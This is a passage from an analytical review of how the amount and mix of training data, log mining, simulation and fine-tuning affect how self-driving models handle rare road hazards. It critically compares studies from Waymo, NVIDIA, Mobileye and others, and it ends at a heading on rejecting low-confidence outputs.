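Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 recorded scenes in a simulator for the closed-loop test. Scores for efficiency and navigation rose steadily with more data. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 demonstrations. Obedience to traffic rules improved unevenly, which they attribute to the training method, because the network has to infer the rules from pictures and paths. They suggest that after the early gains, slightly more accurate paths no longer make most scenes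 safer, so further progress depends on which situations the data contain. That is plausible, but 100 scenes is a small test, and they acknowledge that the open-loop and closed-loop conditions didn't fully match.

### Adding examples of two rare scenario types

The same team tested directly whether the mix of data matters. They sorted 2 million demonstrations into 23 scenario types and picked two on which the model did badly. They retrained the model with more examples of those two types but kept the total amount of data constant.

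| Scenario type | Demonstrations of that type | Open-loop error | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change involving a side road | 4,972 | 0.788 | |
| | 7,218 | 0.711 | −9.7% |
| | 21,836 | 0.529 | −32.9% |
| Side road to main road or highway | 643 | 0.786 | |
| | 1,485 | 0.653 | −16.9% |
| | 2,569 | 0.593 | −24.6% |

The first step added 45% more data for one type and 131% more for the other, although Zheng and colleagues describe the steps as doubling and quadrupling the data. The last improvement, a fall from 0.786 to 0.593, is 24.6%, not the 22.8% they report.

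Adding about 17,000 demonstrations of the lane changes cut the error on them by a third. If that error had followed the curve for the whole dataset, the same improvement would have required about 15 million extra demonstrations of all types. For the second type, fewer than 2,000 extra demonstrations gave an improvement that would otherwise have required about 7 million.

Adding the right examples doesn't seem to change how quickly returns diminish very much, though. Between the first and last rows, error fell with the number of relevant examples with an exponent of about 0.27 for the lane changes and 0.20 for the other type, both close to 0.188. The saving comes mainly from not having to collect thousands of ordinary demonstrations with every useful one.

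This is good evidence that composition matters, but the test was open-loop only, so it is unclear whether the model would have driven more safely in these scenarios. Both types were also only moderately rare. The rarer one made up one demonstration in 3,100, and its 643 examples amount to nearly five hours of driving. A developer with that much data is in a much better position than one with a single clip.

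### A scenario type left out of training

Zheng and colleagues also removed two scenario types from the training data: steering around an obstacle on a highway and waiting to turn. They excluded test examples that also belonged to any of the 21 remaining types, and trained models on 50,000, 700,000 and 2 million demonstrations.

With 50,000 demonstrations, the model made larger errors on the types missing from its training data than on similar types it had trained on. The gap narrowed quickly with more data. With 2 million, the model did better on the highway obstacles than on some scenarios it had trained on. Zheng and colleagues call this combinatorial generalisation. The model had learned to drive fast from some recordings and to steer around obstacles at low speed from others, and it could apparently combine the two.

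This is the best evidence among these driving studies that a system can handle a kind of case it has never seen. It also supports the view that the missing mass of whole scenes overstates the danger.

But the training data contained the parts that the model combined. A flooded road may require something that a model cannot learn from ordinary recordings, such as judging the depth of brown water. The test was again open-loop and covered only two types, both requiring normal driving. Nobody tested whether the model could combine familiar parts into a decision to stop and hand over.

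### When the network is too small

In *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a deliberately simple network on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving from more than ten countries. They trained and tested it in different areas, so it couldn't score well by memorising streets. Lane keeping made up 91.8% of the data, turns 5.2% and lane changes 3%.

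They measured how far the predicted position was from the true one after three seconds. If the error after 16 hours of data counts as 1, their fitted curve for h hours is

error = 0.543 + 1.358 × h^(−0.396).

The first number is the error that would remain however much data was added. It also differed by manoeuvre. The error could fall to about 55% of its level at 16 hours for lane keeping and about 58% for turning, but only to 64% for lane changes. An average dominated by lane keeping would hide the smaller improvement on lane changes.

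Naumann and colleagues estimate that after 8,192 hours, another 1% improvement would take about 4,000 more hours, 3% would take 29,000, and 5% would take 273,000. The increase is steep because the error is already close to the floor. At 8,192 hours it is 0.581 on this scale, and even infinite data could reduce it by only about 7%.

The floor was due at least partly to the network. When the team replaced the network's image-processing part with a larger one, raising the total from 18.4 million to 31.5 million parameters, it matched the old 8,192-hour result with about 3,000 hours of data. For lane changes, it needed 78% less data to do so. The estimate of 273,000 hours is therefore a poor guide to what a large modern system would need. It is also a small amount of driving for a company with a big fleet, since Tesla's cars cover it in about an hour and a half at the rate Elluswamy gives.

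Forecasts from such curves also tend to be too optimistic. Based on data up to 2,048 hours, the team's formula predicted that the network would need 4,793 hours to reach an accuracy that actually took 8,192 hours.

The closed-loop results were much worse. The team tested the networks on two simulated highways with little traffic, where the main task was to stay in the lane. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at around one kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. Neither enlarging the networks nor altering the training images to look more like the simulator helped.

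### Closed-loop improvement at Waymo

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports a more encouraging result from Waymo, based on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. The models predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds. Their inputs are the positions and speeds of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights, rather than camera images.

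The team trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, at seven computing budgets. For each budget, they looked for the best balance of model size and data. Their fits imply that with ten times the computing power, the best model is about 4.3 times as large and trains on about 2.8 times as many examples.

They then adapted the models to drive a given route and tested them in 30-second simulations chosen to be interesting and diverse. A run counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or travelled a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. The number of failures kept falling as the training budget grew, and the curve resembled the one for open-loop error.

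This is evidence against the idea that imitation always stops improving closed-loop driving. But it doesn't isolate the effect of data, because model size and computing power increased too. The failure count includes slowness as well as crashes, so crashes may not have fallen at the same rate as the total. Baniodeh and colleagues caution that their range of budgets is too narrow to establish a power law. Their curves level off towards a floor, which might be due to real unpredictability in traffic, or only to repeated data and the limited description of the scene.

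At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so needed far more data for its size. The team suspects this is partly because most driving is straight ahead, so a model has to train on a lot of data to learn the less common manoeuvres.

A fleet can also learn from other people's driving. Models trained only on the other road users around Waymo's cars could still predict the Waymo car's own movements. Ten miles of observing others were as useful for training as two or three miles of demonstration by the Waymo car. This could help with rare manoeuvres, since a car may record another driver swerving around a mattress long before it has to do so itself.

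### Noticing the other car too late

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, June 2026) examines what a driving model learns internally as its training data grow. The researchers took recorded scenes from Waymo's public dataset, excluding those with traffic lights or overpasses, and trained small imitation models on 100 to 80,000 of them. They also trained models by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises in a simulator and receives rewards for good driving.

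| Training | Scenes | Left the road | Hit a vehicle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 30.2% |
| Imitation | 10,000 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 61.5% |
| Imitation | 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 58.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 100 | 8.8% | 9.1% | 49.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 10,000 | 3.4% | 2.3% | 98.9% |

The closed-loop results roughly followed power laws at first, but imitation levelled off somewhere between 10,000 and 20,000 scenes. Beyond that, eight times as much data had almost no effect on collisions. All the imitation models had only 1.4 million parameters, so a larger one might have continued to improve. With the same 10,000 scenes, reinforcement learning in the simulator cut collisions by about two thirds compared with imitation. The team didn't train the reinforcement learning models on more scenes, so it is unknown where they would level off.

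Jeon and colleagues used linear probes to see what the models had learned. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity, here where another vehicle will be in one to four seconds. If the probe does better than one trained on the raw input, the network has probably computed something useful about that vehicle.

With more data, the models became better at ignoring distant vehicles, but not at detecting a nearby one about to hit them. In the seconds before a collision, the imitation model's internal signal about the nearby area was weak and diffuse. It became strong only in the last second, which the team considers too late to avoid the crash. The reinforcement learning model seemed to have the same weakness, but it crashed so rarely that there were few cases to analyse.

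Another test removed all the other vehicles from the scene. Both kinds of model left the road more often, even though driving should be easier without traffic. They had evidently come to depend on traffic, perhaps because nearly all their training scenes contained it. More data reduced this dependence but did not eliminate it. A model can therefore have a low average collision rate and still have learned habits that fail in scenes that were rare in its training data, including ones as ordinary as an empty road.

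### Why the driving studies disagree

*What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the differences by comparing two kinds of planner in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One planner gives a single best path. The other is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and refines it into one of several plausible paths. The single-path planner's progress slowed after about 8,000 training scenes, while the diffusion planner improved by a similar amount each time the training data doubled, up to the largest dataset.

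A likely reason is that human drivers differ. If half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner that minimises its average error may steer for the middle, and extra recordings make it more confident in that wrong answer. A planner that can represent both choices doesn't have this problem. This fits the doubts about Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that ambiguity makes rare cases harder to learn, since how much ambiguity harms learning seems to depend on the kind of model.

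| Study | Networks | Closed-loop test | Result with more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | One fixed design | 100 rebuilt scenes | Safety gains slow after 200,000 to 700,000 demonstrations |
| Naumann and colleagues | 18 and 32 million parameters | Two quiet highways | No gain after 256 hours |
| Baniodeh and colleagues | 0.9 to 118 million parameters, growing with the data | Varied 30-second scenes | Failures keep falling |
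| Jeon and colleagues | 1.4 million parameters for imitation | Scenes without traffic lights | Imitation levels off near 10,000 to 20,000 scenes |
| Holtz and colleagues | Single-answer and diffusion planners | 220 routes in CARLA | Only the single-answer planner slows |

Model size explains some of the pattern, because the Waymo team enlarged its models along with the data. It can't explain all of it, because NVIDIA's larger networks stopped improving at the same point as its small one.

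The simulators probably matter too. NVIDIA's networks trained on real camera images and then drove using rendered ones, while Waymo's models received lists of positions and road lines, which are much the same in a simulator as on the road.

Pure imitation also leaves a model badly prepared to correct its own steering errors. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so the recordings rarely show how to get back there, and more recordings of good driving don't help much. To teach recovery, Holtz and colleagues shift and rotate the model's view of the scene during training, as if the car had drifted. Without this step, the success rate of one of their planners dropped from 57% to 34%, but its open-loop error hardly changed, so an open-loop scaling law would have shown almost none of the difference.

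Finally, a model can learn more from each recording. *DriveVLA-W0* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2025) trained large models to predict the next camera image as well as the driver's path. An image shows how the whole scene develops, whereas a path is only a few numbers. For one model trained on paths alone, increasing the data from 700,000 to 70 million frames reduced the error only from 1.54 to 1.48 metres. With image prediction, the same increase reduced it from 1.60 to 1.06 metres. Li and colleagues say that models trained only on paths level off early, but their results show this clearly for only one model. A second model's error fell from 1.42 to 1.11 metres without image prediction.

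These results suggest that a plateau usually reflects limits in the model, the training method or the test more than a lack of useful information in the field data. Developers should try changing the first three before they conclude that more data is useless or that they need a fleet ten times the size.

### What an average leaves out

We can learn little about the rarest cases from any of these curves. In the ONE-Drive experiment, the rarer of the two scenario types made up 643 of 2 million demonstrations. If the error on that type started near the average and then halved, the average error over all driving would fall by less than 0.02%. Doubling the whole dataset would lower the average error by about 12%, even if all of that improvement came from ordinary roads.

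The tests are also too small to measure performance on rare cases reliably. Zheng and colleagues' open-loop test has 1,300 scenes. A sample of that size in natural proportions would probably contain no example of a type that makes up one scene in 3,100. By the rule of three, a system that passed all of 100 closed-loop scenes could still have a failure rate of 3%.

Dangerous cases can be far rarer than any in these experiments. *M4World* (2026) describes a truck hauling trees, which a driving company's vision system had trouble detecting. Hundreds of thousands of hours of recordings contained fewer than five clips of such a truck. At a rate of five clips per 300,000 hours, collecting 643 examples would take about 39 million hours of driving. Tesla's whole fleet would need about nine days at Elluswamy's rate, if the cars recognised every such truck and uploaded the clip.

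Adding data from ordinary driving can make a model worse at difficult manoeuvres. Li and colleagues first trained several models on a large set of general driving, then on a smaller set of challenging scenes. Some models that learned only from drivers' paths did worse on the challenging scenes than they did without the first stage. Li and colleagues think these models had adapted too closely to the common actions in the large dataset. The versions that also predicted images benefited from the same data.

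In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divided a pool of driving clips into groups, such as clips from Pittsburgh and clips from Las Vegas, and fitted a curve to the benefit of adding clips from each group. By always adding clips from the group expected to help most, they matched the result of training on the whole pool with 42% fewer clips. But they chose clips to improve an average score for good driving, so the method would not necessarily favour clips that contained a rare hazard.

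### Rare facts and rare objects outside driving

Language models are unusually well suited to testing the effects of rarity because researchers can search their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. The 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. The team also retrained a smaller model without some of the documents, and it did worse on the corresponding questions. The higher accuracy on common facts was therefore caused at least partly by their frequency, and not just by popular facts being easier.

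In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues found a similar pattern across about 4,000 concepts in 34 models that link pictures with text. Each tenfold increase in the number of training examples of a concept raised accuracy on it by roughly the same amount, so going from 10 examples to 100 helps about as much as going from 100,000 to a million. This is a strong reason to collect examples of rare concepts first.

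The models in both studies are old, and today's have learned far more. It is now more useful to ask whether a model can handle a rare case without many examples of it, by combining things it has learned elsewhere. Two other studies, both from 2025, give somewhat different answers for CLIP, a widely used family of models that match images with captions. Thaddäus Wiedemer and colleagues tested CLIP on pairs of objects that never appeared together in its training data. They could predict its performance from how often each object appeared separately, which suggests that it can recombine familiar objects fairly well. Helen Qu and Sang Michael Xie found that CLIP recognised common objects less accurately when they appeared in unusual combinations, even though its training data contained plenty of examples of each object.

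This makes the ONE-Drive result on missing scenario types more believable, but it also suggests that a driving system that has learned to recognize mattresses and motorways separately may still be worse at detecting a mattress on a motorway.

Some facts can't be put together from parts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech give the example of birthdays, since knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help with the next person's. They show that, under certain assumptions, if 20% of such facts appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only learned to imitate the text will get at least about 20% of them wrong. The Good-Turing estimate also uses the share of items seen exactly once. Road hazards probably fall between birthdays and new pairs of familiar objects. Experience with one kind of fallen branch should help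 with another, but a driver can't work out from other roads that a particular underpass floods deeply.

### More places or more demonstrations

The driving studies mostly increase the number of locations and the number of recordings at each location together, so they can't show which matters more. Fanqi Lin and colleagues separated these effects for robot arms in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected more than 40,000 human demonstrations of household tasks such as pouring water, and varied the number of places, the number of objects and the number of demonstrations for each.

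The robots' performance with new objects in new places improved roughly as a power law in the number of different places and objects they had trained on. Once each place or object had enough demonstrations, adding more made little difference. Using this result, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar surroundings.

If the same holds for driving, a fleet's total mileage is a poor measure of how useful its data is. Hundreds of recordings of the same flooded street in one storm might teach a model less than a few dozen from different streets and storms. Developers could test this with little effort by holding the number of flood recordings constant and varying the number of storms they come from. The robot results don't show whether this is true for driving, because the new places were ordinary rooms rather than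 rare hazards, and a robot that spills water one time in ten does much less damage than a car that misjudges floodwater that often.

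## Experiments that search for or simulate rare cases

A developer who wants flood recordings from many different storms can search the fleet's logs, which may already contain some that nobody has noticed, or produce more in a simulator, instead of waiting for more storms. Both methods deliberately raise the share of rare cases in the training data. The ONE-Drive experiment suggests that this can help, since fewer than 2,000 extra demonstrations of one scenario type helped as much as about 7 million ordinary ones would have.

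### Mining rare scenes from logs

*WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo searched its logs to build a public dataset of 4,021 rare scenes, each 20 seconds long. Waymo's software had already labelled the road users, lanes and movements in the recordings. The team combined rules based on these labels with a model that interprets images and text, and sorted the scenes into 11 categories. Most categories cover familiar sources of trouble, such as roadworks, cyclists, vehicles that cut in, and debris (including animals and furniture). One is for hand-picked difficult scenes, and another is for scenes that fit no other category.

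In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the automatic filter kept 6,888 miles, or about 0.1%, which saved human reviewers a lot of work. The reviewers accepted 30% of those miles, leaving about 2,070, or 0.03% of the total.

Scenes that take up one mile in 3,100 are not very rare for a large fleet. At that rate, Waymo's 170 million driverless miles would include about 55,000 miles of such scenes. The 0.03% is also the total for all the categories, so a particular kind of debris could be thousands of times rarer.

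The reviewers' 30% is evidence about the filter's false alarms, not about the rare scenes it missed. To estimate those, someone would have to review a random sample of the 6.38 million miles that the filter discarded. If they checked 3,000 miles and found nothing, then by the rule of three, rare scenes could still occur on up to 0.1% of the discarded miles, or about 6,400 miles, which is three times as many as the search found.

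Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *nuReasoning*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose AI model, to filter logs from Motional, a self-driving company. The model scored 30-second clips from the front camera from 1 (normal driving) to 10 (very difficult or rare scenes). Human experts checked the clips that scored 5 or more and confirmed 81.72% of them. This doesn't show that the filter was better than Waymo's, because Motional's engineers had already filtered the logs and the two teams used different criteria.

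Motional's criterion has a serious drawback for finding cases to reject, because it misses cars that should have reacted to something unusual and didn't. A clip qualifies only if something unusual made the car change its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes. This usefully excludes a strange object that nobody needed to react to, but it also excludes a car that drives into deep water at a steady speed.

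Waymo's dataset has a related limitation. For some scenes, experts rated three possible paths from 0 to 10, and the team made sure that at least one path scored above 6. A system can learn from these ratings that stopping is sometimes the best path, but not how to recognise a scene in which every path is bad and the car should have turned back earlier.

Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, searched for rare cases without a list of hazards. They used a language model to extract the elements of each scene from written descriptions, and gave each element a rarity score of roughly log(N/n), where N is the number of images and n is the number that contain the element. An element in 18 of 180,000 images therefore scores about 13 times as high as one in half of them. An image's score is the sum of its elements' scores, adjusted so that many ordinary objects don't add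 up to a high score. The team took the top 1.25% of images, about 2,500, and kept 1,000 after human review.

This method can find geese or a ship on a trailer even if nobody was looking for them, but only if the description mentions them. In general, mining finds only what the developers' rules or models can describe, and only among events a car has already recorded. Even a perfect search of the logs in *M4World* would have found fewer than five clips of a truck hauling trees.

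### Starting from a failure

In active learning, a program chooses which unlabelled examples people should label next. A common method is to pick the examples on which the current model is least confident. This can waste labelling effort if many of those examples are ambiguous, and it misses mistakes that the model makes confidently. These problems did not arise in the theoretical result on learning with chosen queries, because the learner could ask about any input and always got the right answer.

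An alternative is to start from a known failure and look for others like it. Mobileye's Meteor does this automatically. Mobileye describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Meteor examines scenes in the training set that the current model gets wrong and forms a hypothesis about the cause. In one example, the hypothesis was that the model gives too little weight to people whose head or legs are hidden.
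2. It writes search queries based on the hypothesis, such as "feet hidden by car hood".
3. It retrieves matching scenes from millions of hours of driving. Each clip in the index has a description of about 120 words, scores for properties such as visibility and rarity, and a list of numbers that the search uses to find similar scenes.
4. It tests the model on the retrieved scenes. If the error is much higher than average, it accepts the hypothesis.
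5. It adds a selection of the scenes to the training data. If there are too few real ones, a companion tool called Genario can generate variations, for instance with snow or at night.

Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a failure on one scene in ten million has almost no influence, even if the model fails on that kind of scene every time. Mobileye wants to minimise this instead:

the maximum, over kinds of scenario s, of the average error on variations of s.

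A kind of scenario on which the model always fails then gets attention, however rare it is. Mobileye compares this with boosting, an older method that repeatedly gives more weight to the individual examples a model gets wrong. Boosting works badly when some labels are wrong, because it gives more weight to the mislabeled examples. Averaging over many variations of a scenario greatly reduces the effect of a single bad label.

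This objective takes no account of how often a scenario occurs or how much harm it does, so it could direct effort to aeroplanes on the road (one of Mobileye's examples) before something more common. It could also keep directing effort to ambiguous scenes such as brown water of unknown depth, where Meteor would correctly identify a repeatable failure that more photographs would not fix.

Meteor is designed to find repeatable failures. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) excludes "black swan" events, which it describes as essentially unrepeatable combinations of rare conditions. Ignoring a failure caused by a faulty label makes sense, but a dangerous event that has happened only once is harder to dismiss. In the earlier example with 10,000 equally rare kinds of event, about 3,700 have occurred exactly once after ten billion miles. A search for a second real example of any of these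 would find nothing, although each will probably happen again. Generated variations could help, but Meteor would then be testing whether the model fails on generated scenes.

Mobileye's announcement of Meteor on 27 May 2026 and its post explaining the method include no measured results, so we can't tell from them how often Meteor's hypotheses are right or whether fixing one failure causes others. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's argument that rare examples get lost in the noise of common ones is a reason to expect some benefit, but it isn't a test of the tool.

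### Generating the missing camera views

Ordinary dashcams have recorded many strange events, but the videos are awkward to use as training data because they show only the view ahead, and driving models usually take images from several cameras. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the car's movement from the front video and then uses a video-generation model to produce the side and rear views.

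The team tested this on Alpamayo-R1, an existing driving model that takes four views as input. Two of the views were real or cropped from the real front view, and the other two were generated. They trained the model further on different sets of data, then let it drive in a closed-loop simulator built from recordings of rare events, including unusual vehicles and complicated junctions.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
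|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random recordings and real rare scenes | 0.764 | 0.0% |
| Random recordings and rare scenes with generated side views | 0.748 | 0.0% |
| The same, and rare scenes from Waymo's dataset with generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views were nearly as useful as real ones, which suggests that existing dashcam videos could be used to produce training data. But the events were real, so this experiment doesn't show that a generator can supply events nobody has filmed.

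The evidence that training on rare scenes prevents collisions is weak. The paper describes a test on 53 events, but its collision rates fit a total of about 18. With that total, the system trained on random recordings had two collisions, and the one trained with rare scenes added had none. This difference could easily be luck, since even a system with a true collision rate of 15% would have a 5% chance of getting through 18 events without a collision. About four fifths of the improvement in the driving score came from the random recordings. Some of the rest may come from having more data, because the team didn't test adding an equal number of random recordings instead of the rare scenes.

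Adding Waymo's scenes brought back one collision, at a complicated junction, and lowered the driving score for such junctions from 0.747 to 0.699. Looking for a reason in the data, Liu and colleagues found that a worker or police officer directed traffic in 62 of the original rare scenes but in none of Waymo's. Only 52 of Waymo's scenes had temporary lanes or weak markings, compared with 671 of the original ones. One collision is little evidence, but the counts show that a category for difficult junctions can contain quite different scenes in two datasets.

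### Simulating scenes from scratch

A simulator can also create the whole event. In *RoboTron-Sim*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 28,130 real samples and 47,553 from the CARLA simulator. The simulated data covered 13 kinds of dangerous event, such as pedestrians stepping out and vehicles cutting in. They also contained much more night driving, rain and turning than the real data. Night driving made up 41% of the simulated samples and 12% of the real ones.

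Adding the simulated data reduced the nighttime collision rate from 2.71% to 1.56%. This was an open-loop test on real recordings, so a "collision" means only that the planned path would have hit something.

Xiao and colleagues also simulated a dataset with the same mix of scenes as the real one, so the effect of the mix can be separated from the effect of using simulated data at all. The table gives the average distance in metres between the planned path and the human driver's. VAD is an older driving model.

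| Model and training data | Night | Turns | Rain | Straight roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTron-Sim, real data only | 1.40 | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.59 |
| RoboTron-Sim, real data and ordinary simulated scenes | 1.00 | 1.21 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| RoboTron-Sim, real data and difficult simulated scenes | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| VAD, real data only | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.78 |

On turns, difficult scenes halved the error, while ordinary ones reduced it by only 8%. The ordinary scenes helped more on straight roads. Some of the improvement came from correcting an unusual weakness, because with real data alone RoboTron-Sim did much worse than VAD at night and on turns. Its final error was 14% lower than VAD's at night and 26% lower on turns. VAD gained almost nothing from the simulated scenes in these conditions, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to simulated images looking different from real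 ones. To help their own model, they gave it information about which images were simulated and how each camera was positioned.

Night, rain and turns are difficult, but none of them is rare. The paper reports no separate results for the 13 dangerous kinds of event, so we don't know whether simulated pedestrians stepping out made the model better with real ones.

Waymo now generates scenes on a much larger scale. In February, Waymo (2026) announced its World Model, which produces realistic camera images and matching lidar data (laser distance measurements). In one demonstration, the simulation first follows a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then continues with generated images as the Waymo car avoids it. By then, the company's driving system had covered billions of miles in simulation and nearly 200 million driverless miles on real roads. According to Digital Today, the World Model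 is based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, and its broad world knowledge lets it simulate events that are hard to record in large numbers, such as extreme weather.

This could reduce one limit on field data, because Genie 3 can draw on videos from outside the fleet. But the number of virtual miles doesn't indicate how many kinds of event they contain, or whether the simulated events unfold as real ones would. A generated flood can look convincing even if the car in it floats at the wrong depth. Waymo's car drove into the flood in San Antonio about ten weeks after the announcement, but it isn't clear whether the company had simulated such floods by then, so the accident doesn't test the World Model.

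### Making dangerous moments more frequent in tests

Simulation can also speed up the measurement of safety. In a 2023 study in *Nature*, Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and colleagues used a method they call dense reinforcement learning to train the vehicles around a test car to make dangerous manoeuvres at critical moments. They then corrected the results for how rarely such manoeuvres occur.

Suppose another driver cuts in sharply on one trip in 100,000, and the test car crashes in one of every ten such cases. The true crash rate is one in a million trips. If the simulator produces the cut-in on one trip in ten, it occurs 10,000 times as often as in reality, so the testers count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. The estimate is still one in a million on average, but the testers see a crash about every 100 simulated trips.

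Teaching the surrounding vehicles when to act is hard because nearly all moments on the road are harmless. Feng and colleagues removed the harmless moments from the training sequences and joined the critical ones together, which is a practical way to address the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng describe. In track tests of a real automated car surrounded by simulated traffic, the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

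The correction works only if the developers know how often each manoeuvre happens in normal traffic, which they estimate from field data. If their traffic model gives an event a probability of zero, accelerated testing will never produce it. The method can therefore measure the danger from sharp cut-ins efficiently, but not the danger from floods if the model leaves them out.

### Losing knowledge of rare objects

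Many recent driving models start as general vision-language models, which have learned from huge collections of pictures and text and may already recognise objects that no fleet has recorded. Developers then train these models further on driving data, which is called fine-tuning.

Mao and colleagues used their 1,000 rare scenes to test how much of this knowledge models keep after fine-tuning for driving. They asked models to name the noteworthy objects in each scene, and a language model graded each object as clearly perceived, vaguely perceived or missed. The driving models' scores were between 30% and 74% of those of the general models they were built from. For example, RecogDrive-8B scored 41.3 out of 100, while its base model scored 55.2.

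Performance on common tasks can hide this loss. When the team fine-tuned all the parameters of one small model, its score on traffic questions rose from 28.7 to 35.4, but its score for noteworthy objects fell from 36.8 to 23.6. The training data came from 15 sources and included many unusual scenes, so variety alone didn't prevent the loss. The loss was smaller with an adapter that leaves the original network unchanged and adds small specialised modules for different kinds of scene. With the adapter, the model scored 29.0 for noteworthy objects, or 79% of its original score, and 41.0 on traffic questions.

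Some of the apparent forgetting may be a change in how the models answer. A model that has learned to give short answers about driving might not mention a goose that it would still brake for. But Mao and colleagues show scenes in which RecogDrive missed kerbs and rocks that its base model had recognised, and so planned unsafe paths. Their benchmark scores only the models' written answers, so it doesn't measure how often forgetting leads to unsafe paths. The result is still a good reason to test a system on old rare cases after training it on new ones.

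### Describing the right action but taking another

A model can also recognise a rare situation and still respond badly. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, tested ten models that generate written reasoning before planning a path. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, contains a thousand scenes with road closures, accidents, bad weather and other unusual conditions. One model's written reasoning called for slowing down and steering slightly left because part of its lane was closed, but its planned path went straight ahead at the same speed.

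Each explanation contained four steering and acceleration actions. Depending on the model, at least one of the four differed from the planned action in 50% to 97% of the scenes. Counted individually, 50% to 77% of the stated actions matched the planned ones.

Wagner and colleagues then discarded the planned paths and used a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the stated actions. This improved the planning scores of eight of the ten models. These eight seem to be weak at turning a decision into a path, so more recordings that help them recognise lane closures might not help much. The San Antonio car had a similar problem in one respect, because it detected the water and slowed down but didn't stop.

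The two exceptions, versions of Alpamayo, were the best planners in the test, and their planned paths were better than their explanations. Removing the written reasoning from either one barely changed its driving score. Training on explanations may still help, since Huang and colleagues found that it improved planning even when the model wrote no explanation while driving. But a sensible explanation isn't evidence that a model has learned to handle a rare case. All of these tests were open-loop, and the planning score that Wagner and colleagues used correlates only moderately (0.59) with closed-loop results.

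### How other road users behave in simulators

In closed-loop tests, however, other road users often behave unrealistically. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, point out that most simulators either replay recorded movements or use simple rules. A replayed pedestrian keeps walking the same path even if the car has stopped in the way. A rule-based driver may follow the car in front sensibly but never get out to pick up something that has fallen off a truck.

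Gu and colleagues used language models to control some of the road users, giving the models written instructions about who each road user was and what that person wanted. They designed more than 50 types of scenario by hand and placed them in over 230 real street scenes. They then tested eight planners that had not trained on these scenarios, scoring each out of 1 for making progress safely. The best planner scored 0.651, and one based entirely on rules scored 0.644. One of the learned planners made the most progress but scored only 0.373 because it was so often unsafe.

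Simulating more realistic behaviour takes longer, however. For the safety scores, the team generated the pedestrians' movements in advance and replayed them to every planner. This brought back some of the original problem, because the pedestrians could not react to the car. A smaller set of planners faced road users who responded in real time, and those tests took ten times as long. In a check of ten scenario types, the simulated people did what the scenario required about 89% of the time, but they moved about twice as fast as the people in real recordings. A car that learned from them might expect pedestrians to clear the road sooner than they really do.

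### Kinds of case that nobody listed

Nearly all of these experiments choose some kinds of rare case, add examples of them, and test on the same kinds or on common conditions. Success shows that a developer can fix a known weakness, which is useful, but it doesn't show how many other weaknesses remain.

Suppose a catalogue covers 1,000 of the 10,000 equally rare kinds of event in the earlier example, and the system initially fails on all 10,000. If targeted training fixes every kind in the catalogue, a test based on the catalogue will show a 100% drop in failures, but long-tail failures on real roads will have fallen by only 10%. In practice, the benefit is probably larger, because developers tend to list the more common kinds first, and what a system learns about one kind may help with another. The catalogue test can't measure either effect.

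Mobileye argues that the long tail can be enumerated with the right tools for describing it. That may be true of the kinds of rare cases that have already caused visible failures. But according to the theory of missing mass, how often each kind appears in a log doesn't determine how many other kinds exist.

Zheng and colleagues left two types of scenario out of training, which comes closer to what is needed, although people chose those types in advance too. A stronger test would be to fix the catalogue, train on it, and then record several more months of driving. Reviewers who didn't know which system had been driving could sort the failures by whether the catalogue included their kind. If targeted training helps with unfamiliar cases, failures of kinds missing from the catalogue should be less frequent per mile than before the training.

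## Tests of whether models reject what they should

A system that encounters a hazard its developers did not list can still avoid harm if it detects that its answer is unreliable. Researchers can test this ability by sorting a model's answers by confidence, having it reject the least confident ones, and counting the errors that remain.

### How far real classifiers fall short of the ideal

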